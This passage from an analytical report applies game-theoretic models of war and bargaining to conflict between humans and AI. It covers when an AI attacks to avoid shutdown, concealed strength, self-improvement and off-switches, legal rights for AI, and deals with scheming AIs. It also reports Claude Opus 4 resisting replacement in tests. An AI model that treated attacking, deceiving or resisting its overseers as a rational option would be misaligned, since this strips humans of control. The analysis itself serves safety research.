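When peace is secure, compromise is better in every row, and its lead over attacking grows from 21 to 1,020 as patience increases. When h is 1 per cent, more patience shifts the advantage towards attacking. Compromise is clearly better at a discount factor of 0.9 and barely better at 0.99, but at 0.999 attacking is worth almost nine times as much.

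This is because a secure peace and a victory both provide income forever. For a very patient side, the one-off loss from attacking hardly matters, so it compares g, the income from peace (0.6 in the example), with vw, the average income from an attack (0.5). But if peace carries a constant risk of ending, its total value cannot exceed g/h, here 60, while the value of victory keeps growing with patience.

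Even when a peace is secure, patience helps it only if g, what peace gives a player each round, is greater than vw, what the player can expect each round after a fight. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, neither player could break a settlement once both had chosen it, but settling gave each player only 20 a round. Fighting gave each an even chance of 100 a round, or 50 on average, so a long future favoured conflict.

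More patient players also need peace to be much safer before they prefer compromise. With the numbers above, a side with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers compromise if h is at most about 1 per cent. At 0.999 the limit is 0.025 per cent, and at 0.9999 it is 0.002 per cent. An AI that plans much further ahead than its predecessor could therefore attack under a shutdown policy that the earlier AI tolerated.

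### When each side's fear raises the other's risk

For compromise to last, the inequality must hold for both sides, each with its own values of g, h, v, w and K. The two sides' risks are linked because each side's h depends on whether the other chooses to attack. Saklakov keeps h fixed but acknowledges that an AI expecting an imminent attack would have a stronger incentive to confront.

If humans shut systems down partly out of fear, the same AI can be peaceful or dangerous depending on what the humans expect. Take Saklakov's AI with δ at 0.99 and K at 20, which cooperates if h is below about 0.27 per cent. Suppose humans who feel safe shut it down in only 0.1 per cent of rounds, for routine reasons. Cooperating is then worth 91 to the AI and confronting is worth 79, so it stays peaceful and the humans are right to feel safe. If they are afraid and shut it down in 1 per cent of rounds, cooperating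 is worth only 50, so the AI attacks and their fear is also justified.

Both situations sustain themselves, even though the AI's goals and abilities are the same in each. Raising the risk of shutdown from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent would be enough to make this AI attack instead of keeping the peace.

War can also break out when only one side has a reason to start it. Suppose both sides have the payoffs in the combined example and face a background risk of 0.2 per cent a round, but humans have a discount factor of 0.99 and the AI has one of 0.999. For humans, compromise is worth about 50 and attacking is worth 30. For the AI, compromise is worth about 200 and attacking is worth 480. Humans who realised that the AI would gain by attacking would do better to strike first, as they would under moderate economic integration.

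Peace can fail even if both sides satisfy the inequality, because each may worry that the other will misjudge the situation. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study this in a repeated game that ends as soon as either side attacks. T, P and S are now total payoffs from the start of the war onward. Because P is greater than S, mutual attack is always an equilibrium. When both sides know all the payoffs, peace is also an equilibrium if g/(1 − δ) is at least T. This is the same condition for peace as when an attack ends the game and there is no shutdown risk.

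They then make the benefit of peace vary slightly from round to round and give each side its own estimate of it, with a small error. In the most peaceful equilibrium, each side attacks if its estimate falls below some cut-off. A side whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off must allow for the other's having seen a slightly lower figure and decided to attack. In the symmetric case, it regards this as about as likely as not, however accurate the estimates are. It will hold off only if peace is the better choice at even odds of an attack, which requires

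g/(1 − δ) − T > P − S.

The left-hand side is what a player loses by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the right-hand side is what it gains by attacking an opponent that is also attacking. If the gain is larger than the loss, immediate war is the only equilibrium that survives even a tiny amount of uncertainty.

With Salib and Goldstein's war payoffs, peace must therefore be worth more than 6,000 to hold, compared with 5,000 when both sides know the payoffs exactly. Risk dominance gives the same figure, but earlier it only indicated which equilibrium was safer to play. Here, small errors in the two sides' estimates cause a peace worth 5,500 to break down, even though neither side would gain by attacking if it were sure the other would not.

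In the combined example, compromise was worth 30.15 and attacking 30, but the same reasoning suggests that this lead is too small. Suppose a side gets nothing if it holds off under attack, and has a one-in-four chance of winning if it fights back. Fighting back is then worth 0.25 × 100 − 20, or 5, so compromise must be worth over 5 more than attacking, or more than 35. With δ at 0.99, the background risk of shutdown would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent a round for compromise to be worth that much.

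Fear also changes the effect of weapons. If both sides know the payoffs, more destructive weapons help keep the peace because they lower T. But they can also lower S by more than they lower P, which gives a side under threat a stronger reason to strike first. Suppose new weapons reduced T from 5,000 to 4,500, P from 1,000 to 800, and S, the payoff to the victim of a surprise attack, from 0 to −1,500. The minimum value of peace needed to prevent an attack would fall from 5,000 to 4,500 if both sides were certain of the payoffs, but rise from 6,000 to 6,800 if they were not.

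Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that weapons of intermediate power may make war more likely, while extremely destructive ones deter it because they leave little advantage in striking first. A cyberweapon that crippled an unprepared opponent but did little to one already attacking could therefore raise the risk of war.

They also find that unequal strength can make peace easier to sustain when the two sides are uncertain. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side gains little by launching one, so both have less reason to strike first. But the stronger side may attack simply because it expects to win. A clear human advantage over an AI could therefore make peace more secure, but only if shutting the AI down would still leave humans worse off, either because the AI could seriously harm them or because they would lose the benefit of its work.

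## Which settlements both sides prefer to war

So far, this report has treated the payoff from compromise as fixed. In a real conflict, humans and an AI would have to agree on how to divide whatever was in dispute, such as computing power, and each side would accept only a share worth more to it than war.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) set out the model that Goldstein later applied to humans and AI. Fearon argued that because war is costly, two states would both do better to agree on its likely result in advance and skip the fighting. To explain why rational opponents fight, one therefore has to identify what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

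### The bargaining range

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the winner of a war takes all of it. The AI wins with probability p, and a war costs the AI c₁ and humans c₂, whoever wins. On average, the AI gets p − c₁ from fighting and humans get 1 − p − c₂. Both sides therefore prefer peace if the AI's share lies between

p − c₁ and p + c₂.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If the odds are even and war would do 0.1 of damage to each side, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives the AI a share between 0.4 and 0.6. The range is as wide as the combined damage to both sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. If the damage to each side rose to 0.3, the range would run from 0.2 to 0.8. A range exists even if war would harm only humans. If the damage were 0.1 to humans and nothing to the AI, the AI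 would want at least 0.5 and humans would concede up to 0.6.

Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so the AI expects p(1 − d) from fighting. He gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what humans expect from fighting, so the most they would concede is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, his formula puts both ends of the range at 0.4, while the corrected one gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6, as in Fearon's version.

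In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, the two sides have 6,000 to divide if they keep the peace, and each gets 1,000 if both attack. Any division that gives each side more than 1,000 is therefore better for both than mutual attack, which makes the bargaining range very wide. But a side that attacks while the other keeps its word gets 5,000, and no division of 6,000 can give both sides that much.

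Fearon needed three assumptions to show that a range of settlements both sides prefer to war always exists. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about it. Neither side can prefer a 50% chance of winning the whole prize to getting half of it for certain. And the sides must be able to divide the prize finely, or make up the difference with payments or concessions on other issues.

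An AI could violate the second assumption if its goals required most of the world's computing power and half of it were of little use. Suppose it valued a share x at x². With even odds and a cost of 0.1, war would be worth 0.4 to it, and it would need a share of at least 0.63 to do as well in peace. Humans would concede at most 0.6, so no division would satisfy both.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that even such opponents could do better than fight. They could draw lots for the whole prize, with the same odds as a war but none of the destruction. Each side would then expect 0.5 instead of 0.4. But the loser of the draw would have to hand over everything while it could still fight. Powell concluded that a prize that can't be divided is really a commitment problem, because the sides can't bind themselves to carry out a deal they both prefer.

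### When striking first improves the odds

Commitment is also difficult if surprise is valuable. Let p₁ be the AI's chance of winning if it strikes first, and p₂ its chance if humans do. The AI will keep to a settlement only if its share is at least p₁ − c₁, and humans will keep to it only if the AI's share is at most p₂ + c₂. A settlement that both would keep exists only if

p₁ − p₂ ≤ c₁ + c₂.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if humans do, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Either side can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no split of the prize gives both sides that much. If each side loses 0.3 by fighting, a surprise attack is worth only 0.4, and any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize will keep the peace.

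Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. He argued that repetition can't help them, however much they value the future, because the victim of a successful ambush can't punish it. But peace can still hold if each of them gains enough from it in every round, as it can whenever an attack would end the game.

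Weapons can favour the attacker without eliminating the range of settlements both sides prefer to war. If striking first reduces the attacker's losses but doesn't change who wins, the range narrows but never disappears. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely, a side that cares mainly about survival may find war less attractive. A cyberattack that could disable all of an AI's data centres at once would endanger peace mainly if the AI could disable human defences the same way by striking first.

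Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often eliminates every settlement both sides prefer to war. European leaders in 1914 thought the advantage was very large, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology before July of that year. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of these settlements and so make other problems harder to solve. His historical argument is less reassuring for humans and a capable AI, because they have no comparable record of peace and the technology would keep changing.

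He also thought that two states in a stag hunt could easily reach agreement by talking. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) are less confident in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature. In one model they review, only each side itself knows how much it would lose by attacking, and there is a small chance that a side will attack whatever happens. Sides that would lose little attack because they fear such an opponent, sides that would lose slightly more attack because they fear the first group, and under some conditions everyone ends up attacking. Talking can help, but in general only a binding treaty prevents this. In Schelling's model fear did not spread like this, because both sides knew the risks exactly.

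### When one side is gaining power

Even when neither side gains from a surprise attack, peace can fail because one side expects to be weaker later. Fearon modelled this with a prize that the sides divide again in every round. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a round and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so all the rounds together are worth 10. Humans have a 0.8 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.2 chance from the next round on, because the AI will have become more capable. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in every remaining round.

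If war reduces humans' payoff by 1, fighting today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to them. In the next round, fighting will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and the AI will then offer them just enough to keep them from fighting. The most it can offer them today is this round's entire prize, worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so humans attack.

If war also reduces the AI's payoff by 1, fighting today is worth 1 to the AI. Both sides would do better with a permanent split that gives humans a 0.75 share, which would be worth 7.5 to humans and 2.5 to the AI. But the AI can't credibly promise to keep accepting 0.25 once it is strong enough to insist on 0.9.

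Humans in this example attack because they prefer war to the peace they would otherwise have to accept, not because they expect the AI to attack them later. A promise by the AI never to start a war would therefore not solve the problem. Neither side needs to be mistaken for this to happen, since the example assumes that both know the odds and each other's goals.

For a general cost c, humans prefer war today if

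8 − c > 1 + 0.9 × (the larger of 10q − c and 0),

where q is their chance of winning from the next round on. The zero is there because the AI can't leave humans with less than nothing. Fearon's own formula omits this limit, and for a fall to 0.2 it implies that humans would fight even if war cost them 52, over five times the value of everything at stake. With the limit, they fight unless war would cost more than 7.

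The result also depends on who sets the terms later. Powell showed more generally that war is unavoidable if power shifts in one round by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. This holds even if the AI makes the most generous promise it could keep, which is to take only what it could win in a war and leave humans the rest. The table compares the two cases, assuming in Powell's that both sides would lose the same amount from war.

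| Human chance of winning after the shift (0.8 today) | Cost of war above which humans keep the peace, if the AI sets later terms | The same, if the AI takes only what it could win by fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.78 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI sets the terms, a fall in human strength to 0.7 is as dangerous as a fall to 0.2, while a fall of two points is harmless. If humans keep enough bargaining power to hold the AI to the minimum it would accept, the prospect of moderate destruction is enough to deter them from starting a war, even when they expect to become much weaker.

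The speed at which humans lose power matters more than the total they lose. If their chance of winning a war fell from 0.8 to 0.2 over 30 rounds, by two percentage points a round, they would never do better by fighting. With a war cost of 1, the AI could keep them at peace by giving them 88 per cent of the prize in the first round and less in each later one, ending at 10 per cent. Negotiating more often wouldn't make a rapid fall safe, because the AI would also have less to give between one negotiation and the next.

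Patience makes a sudden loss of power more dangerous. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fall in human power from 0.8 to 0.75 leads to war unless the harm to humans from fighting would equal at least 79 per cent of everything at stake. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 25 per cent. When the discount factor is higher, one round's prize is a much smaller part of the total, so the AI can offer little today to make up for what humans will lose.

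All this assumes that the AI will use its new strength to the full. It might instead restrain itself, but humans might not be able to tell beforehand. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies this problem between states. A country close to a decisive lead in AI tries to convince a rival that it won't abuse that lead, and the rival must decide whether to attack before it is too late. In the present example, suppose a restrained AI would leave humans 0.75 in every round, while an unrestrained one would offer 0.75 now and 0.1 in every later round. Waiting is then better than a war worth 7 only if humans are at least 91 per cent sure that the AI is restrained. They can't learn which type they face from an offer of 0.75, since both types would make it.

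The rising side may want to limit its own growth. Fearon noted that in classical balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so that the rivals had less reason to start a preventive war. For the same reason, if humans could verify a cap on an AI's computing power, the AI might do better to accept the cap than to fight while it was still weak.

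### Concessions that change the balance of power

Some things that humans and AI would bargain over are sources of power. Goldstein gives two examples, an off-switch and a right for AI systems to improve themselves. Whichever side concedes, the AI by accepting an off-switch or humans by allowing self-improvement, becomes weaker and can expect to get less in every later negotiation. States have faced this problem with territory. Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

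Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a limited amount would still shift power by a limited amount. But small shifts need not lead to war. Powell reports Fearon's later result that two states dividing territory never fight if small concessions change their chances of winning only slightly. The weaker side gives up territory in steps, and at each step it is just as well off as it would be fighting. War can come when a single concession, such as a mountain pass that can't be divided, makes those chances jump. If the opponents are patient and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, Powell finds that the chance of winning must jump by at least d/(1 − d) to ensure war. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that is 25 percentage points.

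Humans and an AI could probably bargain over self-improvement if they could divide it into small, measurable steps. A universal off-switch seems harder to agree on than off-switches introduced one data centre at a time.

### Hidden strength

Two sides that would both keep a settlement may still fail to agree on one if they are too optimistic about winning a war. Suppose again that war costs each side 0.1 and the prize is worth 1. If each side believes it has a 0.65 chance of winning, each will demand at least 0.55, so they can't agree. In general, no settlement looks better than war to both sides when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs.

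Fearon argued that rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so they can disagree only if each knows something the other doesn't. They could avoid war by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and sometimes a reason to conceal it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a mere claim, and explaining its plan would have helped them stop it. An AI that had found a way past its developer's security would face a similar problem, because proving it would let the developer close the gap.

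War can then follow from a sensible offer. For example, suppose the AI is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.2 chance, and humans think the two equally likely. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so a strong AI will accept no less than 0.7 and a weak one no less than 0.1.

If humans offer 0.7, they avoid war and keep 0.3. If they offer 0.1, a weak AI accepts and they keep 0.9, while a strong one fights and they expect 0.1 from the war. When the AI is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer gives them 0.5 on average, so they make it, and war breaks out half the time. They would make the low offer unless they were at least 75 per cent sure that the AI was strong. Asking the AI doesn't help, because a weak one would claim to be strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.1.

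A mediator couldn't remove the risk either. To guarantee peace, the settlement would have to give any AI 0.7, and humans would do better by always fighting, which is worth 0.4 to them on average. Baliga and Sjöström report that, in general, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the balance of power is private information, even if treaties are binding and nobody gains by striking first. Uncertainty about the other side's willingness to bear the losses of war is easier to handle. If both sides know the odds, each would rather accept a share equal to its chance of winning than fight, whatever its private losses from war would be. Humans and an AI would therefore gain more from a trusted measure of who would win than from learning each other's willingness to bear those losses.

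Goldstein expects such a measure to be very hard to obtain. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a probability of victory. There has never been a war of this kind, and its weapons would be unfamiliar. Biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to a machine, while an attack on data or networks might be decisive. Developers can't read a trained system's plans from its internal workings, and systems often behave unexpectedly in new situations. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which is about rival states, adds that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it.

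Goldstein recognises that these difficulties would make both sides uncertain but would not necessarily make them disagree, and he gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently from people, and many people may assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool. If humans put their chance of winning at 1, they will insist on 0.9 of the prize, and an AI that has an even chance of winning and wants at least 0.4 will have to fight to prove them wrong.

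By Fearon's strict standard, neither reason applies to rational opponents, because both involve sides drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein's claim that war may come even if both sides play their best strategies therefore depends more on private information and bluffing than on these differences. The differences are still plausible causes of war, and perhaps more likely than private information and bluffing. Fearon suspected that leaders' limited ability to cope with complexity might explain more disagreements about military strength than private information does.

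Better information does not always make peace more likely. Powell observed that in the standard models of hidden information, a state that knew exactly what its opponent would accept would always concede it. But Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted and deciding that it would rather fight than grant it. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, which could help two sides agree on a division if their strength is stable. But if humans learned from these tests that their chance of winning was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, they would have a reason to attack.

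The theory is also better at identifying dangerous conditions than at predicting particular wars. In the example with the low offer, humans make the same offer either way, and whether war follows depends on which AI they face. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, makes this point in general and compares explaining why a particular war started to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Fast growth and unlimited war

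Goldstein thinks shifts of power are especially likely between humans and AI, for three reasons. More data and computing power have improved AI systems at a fairly predictable rate, so humans have reason to expect further improvement. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems were scaled up. And AI systems may come to improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. In Fearon's model the last two are the most dangerous, because a sudden jump in power doesn't leave the time for compensation that a gradual rise does.

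His remaining concern is that a war would be hard to limit. He models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt in which limited war gives each side a payoff of 0.4 and total war gives each 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets 0. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too.

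Human opponents have often done this using focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river, a coast or the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Many of these work because both sides have the same kind of thing to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be in human cities. As one remedy, Goldstein considers publishing a list of which computer cluster the AI would lose if it attacked a given city.

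A war without limits would be worse, but the prospect of one should make a settlement easier to find. On Goldstein's numbers, both sides would accept shares between 0.4 and 0.6 if they expect a limited war, and between 0.1 and 0.9 if they expect a total war. Agreed limits could therefore make war more likely while making it less destructive. This effect requires both sides to foresee how a war would develop, and it could disappear if total war also gave a large advantage to whoever struck first.

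Goldstein thinks some factors favour peace. The destruction war causes already gives both sides a reason to bargain, and trade gives them more to lose by fighting. A rising power that benefits from trade also has less reason to demand new terms. Because democracies have rarely fought each other, he also suggests bringing AI systems into democratic institutions or founding a democratic state for them. That last proposal is in tension with his warning elsewhere that the habits that keep peace among humans may not carry over to AI.

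### Promises that collide and promises that bind

The danger so far has come from sides that can't bind themselves, but too much ability to do so can also cause a war. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if every party would have preferred some other outcome. He argues that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human abilities, might not avoid such conflicts merely by being capable. The essay is part of a series on conflict between AI systems, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), but the same problem could arise between an AI and humans.

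Capable players could end up fighting by making incompatible commitments. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate this with Schelling's example of a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. Whoever commits first gets the better price. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

Suppose humans and an AI can each commit irrevocably to taking 0.55 of the prize. If only one commits, the other accepts 0.45, which is better than the 0.4 it expects from war. If neither commits, they split the prize equally, and if both do, they fight. This is a game of chicken, and in the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits half the time and war breaks out in one encounter in four. War happens even though neither side is hiding anything, a surprise attack brings no advantage and the balance of power is steady. *Multi-Agent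 Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the related point that bargaining with hidden information fails because of strategic incentives, so smarter systems won't necessarily bargain better.

A more hopeful reply is that AI systems might be able to prove claims that governments can only assert. An AI might let humans inspect its goals, or change them so that it wanted to keep a promise. For rival states, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests advanced lie detection and AI systems built to refuse to help their own country dominate others. With tools like these, an AI that was growing stronger could bind itself to leave humans 0.75 of the prize in every later round, and humans would have no reason to start the preventive war in the earlier example. If strong AIs could safely prove their strength, a weak AI could no longer pass for a strong one.

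Humans would have to be able to check such a promise, which is difficult while AI systems remain as opaque as Goldstein describes. The promise would also have to survive retraining and bind the AI's copies and successors. Humans cannot open their own intentions to inspection in the same way, so they would have to rely on cruder means, such as legal protections that are hard to repeal. An AI could also use the same powers to make threats. If it could bind itself to a demand within milliseconds, humans would have a reason to make their own threats automatic in advance, and the two commitments might be incompatible.

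## Changing the payoffs so that compromise is worth more

Punishment is the usual legal tool for preventing attacks, but Salib and Goldstein point out that no fine or criminal penalty can make an AI worse off if it already expects humans to shut it down for good. Their proposals, and most others, are therefore meant to make peace more rewarding or victory less rewarding.

### Protection from deletion

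The simplest promise is that humans won't delete an AI or rewrite its goals. Salib and Goldstein compare this promise to a law against cruelty to animals, because it rules out the worst treatment and guarantees little else. The owner could still make the AI work full-time on human projects, or keep it but give nearly all its computers to a more obedient successor. Salib and Goldstein call this exploitation, and the AI's peaceful response is to obey.

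| Payoffs (humans first, AI second) | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit the AI** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Only the top right cell differs from the original prisoner's dilemma, where it gave humans 5,000 and the AI 0. The new right transfers 1,500 from humans to the AI. An AI that expects exploitation now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans still do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. In the only equilibrium, humans exploit and the AI obeys, and both get more than they would from war.

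The transfer, x, has to be large enough to make the AI obey, which requires S + x > P. It also has to leave humans with more than they would get by leaving the AI alone, so T − x > R. A suitable transfer therefore exists only if T − R is greater than P − S, or

T + S > R + P.

If T is 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. If T is 3,999, as in Salib and Goldstein's second example, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the transfer would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, so none works.

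Salib and Goldstein conclude that the right then can't produce a safe equilibrium. This is true if neither side randomises, but the failure is more gradual than they suggest. Suppose T is 3,999 and the transfer is 1,001. Humans would slightly prefer to leave an obedient AI alone, but an AI sure of being left alone would attack. In the randomised equilibrium, the AI attacks in only 0.2 per cent of encounters, whereas without the right it would always attack. If T falls to 3,500, it attacks in about a third of encounters.

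Even when the arrangement works, humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AI, because an AI left alone could get 5,000 by attacking.

The promise is also hard for the AI to trust. Any protection the AI gains reduces the human payoff, so the more generous the right, the more humans gain by withdrawing it. In the example, they would get 5,000 instead of 3,500 by breaking their promise to an obedient AI. If the AI expects this, it attacks first, and both sides are back in the original game. An AI that is growing stronger has even less reason to trust the promise, because its growth also gives humans a motive for preventive war.

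### What developers have promised

A promise that is easy for humans to keep should be easier to believe. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that get significant internal use. Anthropic will interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it doesn't promise to act on those preferences.

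Safety is one of Anthropic's stated reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and strongly preferred to do so by ethical means. When a scenario left it no ethical means, it sometimes used harmful ones.

The company went further for one older model. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and granted its request for somewhere to publish its reflections. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. The blogger TheZvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the original commitments went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

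Anthropic describes keeping the weights as a small and low-cost first step. The low cost makes the promise credible, but a stored model can't pursue its goals, so the AI gains only a chance that somebody will run it again. In Saklakov's example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per round, cooperating is worth 50 to the AI and certain victory is worth 99. If a retired AI had a one-in-ten chance of being restored at once and for good, cooperating would be worth about 55, which is still far too little to remove the incentive to attack.

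### Contract, property and tort rights

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to give AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have. Trade creates new value for both sides, so humans would give up less than they do when they promise protection.

Courts can enforce small contracts for things like computing time, even though they can't enforce a treaty not to attack. These contracts let each side get what it wants gradually, so neither has to seize it all at once.

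Contract rights are useful to an AI only if it also has property rights, which let it keep what it earns, and tort rights, which let it sue people who harm it. Without tort rights, a human could force the AI to accept a bad deal by threatening to damage it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where inquisitors used the threat of prosecution to take wealth from Jewish merchants. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders because they could not collect a debt from someone in prison.

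They would withhold some other rights that humans enjoy. An AI with a right to improve itself might suddenly become much stronger, so humans would have less reason to honour its other rights. An AI with full privacy could hide its strength, making it harder to agree on a settlement. Unlimited copying could soon create far more AIs than people.

Once an AI owns property, a court can also fine it. Salib and Goldstein suggest making its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not investing in weapons or political influence. Because breaching these duties may do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much the breach helped the AI escape control.

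As evidence that trade reduces violence, they cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. These findings make the proposal more plausible, but they come from groups of humans who still need one another's work, so they can't show how a trading partner would behave if it might soon need nothing from the other side.

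Humans could also take an AI's savings without a war, by passing a law. Salib and Goldstein answer a similar worry by pointing to foreign companies and non-citizens, who can't vote but rarely face taxes high enough to make their contracts worthless. Governments that taxed them so heavily would lose the benefits of trade. The same incentive protects an AI only while its future trade is worth more to humans than its savings. If each trade is worth 3 to humans and their discount factor is 0.99, all future trade is worth 300 to them, so they would gain by confiscating savings of 1,000.

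### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would grant these rights by the time an AI reaches moderate power, and preferably as soon as it can use them to its own advantage. They compare less capable systems to children, who can often get out of contracts legally because they might agree to foolish bargains. Granting the rights early would also be a more convincing signal that humans want peace, because humans would be giving something up.

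The main danger of giving an AI rights is that it might use its earnings to become strong enough to win a war easily. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so in the worst case the rights would only delay a war. But a delay could be very bad for humans if they might have won the earlier war and would have no chance in the later one.

Suppose lasting peace is worth 6,000 to humans, immediate war is worth 1,000, and a later war against an overwhelming AI is worth 0. If we ignore what humans gain from trade in the meantime, granting AIs rights is better than immediate war as long as the chance of the later war is below 83 per cent. This is a strong argument for rights, but it depends on immediate war being the alternative. If humans could get 3,000 by not building such an AI, granting rights would be better only if the chance of a later war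 were below 50 per cent. Salib and Goldstein accept that a ban on building dangerous systems until they can be made safe might be wise, but they see many political and practical barriers to it.

### Deals with AI systems that cannot yet win

A developer could also bargain with an AI without waiting for the law to change. *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny and two co-authors, Redwood Research, 2025) is about AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect a more capable system to replace it soon, and that system may well have different goals. Humans and the early AI therefore both have something to lose if the later system takes over.

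Under the proposed deal, the AI would reveal that its goals differ from its developer's, stop sabotaging safety research, and point out security weaknesses. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation, whose trustees would spend it on the AI's behalf as long as this caused no harm. The trustees would hold most of the money until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its word. The delay would give the AI a stake in humans remaining in control, but it would work less well for an impatient AI. To an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a payment ten years away is worth 35 per cent as much as one today.

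How much humans need to offer depends on the AI's alternatives and on how far it trusts them. Suppose the AI has a chance v of taking everything, and humans offer it a share s of future resources that it thinks they will pay with probability c. If its satisfaction is proportional to its share, and we ignore the cost of a takeover attempt, it prefers the deal when

cs > v.

| AI's chance of taking control (v) | Smallest acceptable share if it thinks payment is 20 per cent likely | Smallest acceptable share if it thinks payment is 60 per cent likely |
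|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 50 per cent | No share is enough | 83 per cent |

Humans can't offer more than everything, so a deal is possible only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive what it is promised than to win. A larger offer can make up for some distrust, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous one may make the AI suspicious. An AI that values each additional resource less than the last will accept a smaller share. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, the 50 per cent share in the table falls to 25 per cent.

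The foundation is meant to increase trust, since the AI would not have to rely on the developer to pay later. Developers could also build a record of keeping promises by paying immediately for improvements they can check right away. But the essay *Being honest with AIs* observes that humans control much of what AI systems remember and perceive, so an AI has little independent evidence and can't easily tell a real offer from a test. An AI that reveals its true goals also takes a greater risk than its developer, because the developer keeps the information while the AI may forget the conversation.

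None of this requires the AI to be conscious. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals". Salib and Goldstein also base their argument on how AI systems behave, and leave aside whether they can suffer.

Trust may not be the only obstacle. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives a less than 80 per cent chance that there is a large and clearly recognisable range of acceptable deals. A developer has no authority to promise an AI part of humanity's future, and people alive today may be unwilling or too poorly coordinated to make such a promise. Humans may also find the AI's goals so abhorrent that they would rather risk dealing with its successor.

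Deals could also become useless if AI improves very quickly, because a developer may pass almost at once from having a system it can control without paying to having one that even $100 billion would not satisfy. The same essay suggests starting with deals that both sides can complete and check soon, such as paying an AI for evidence of its own misalignment, which is much easier to check than a promise not to take over.

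### Destroying what a victor would want

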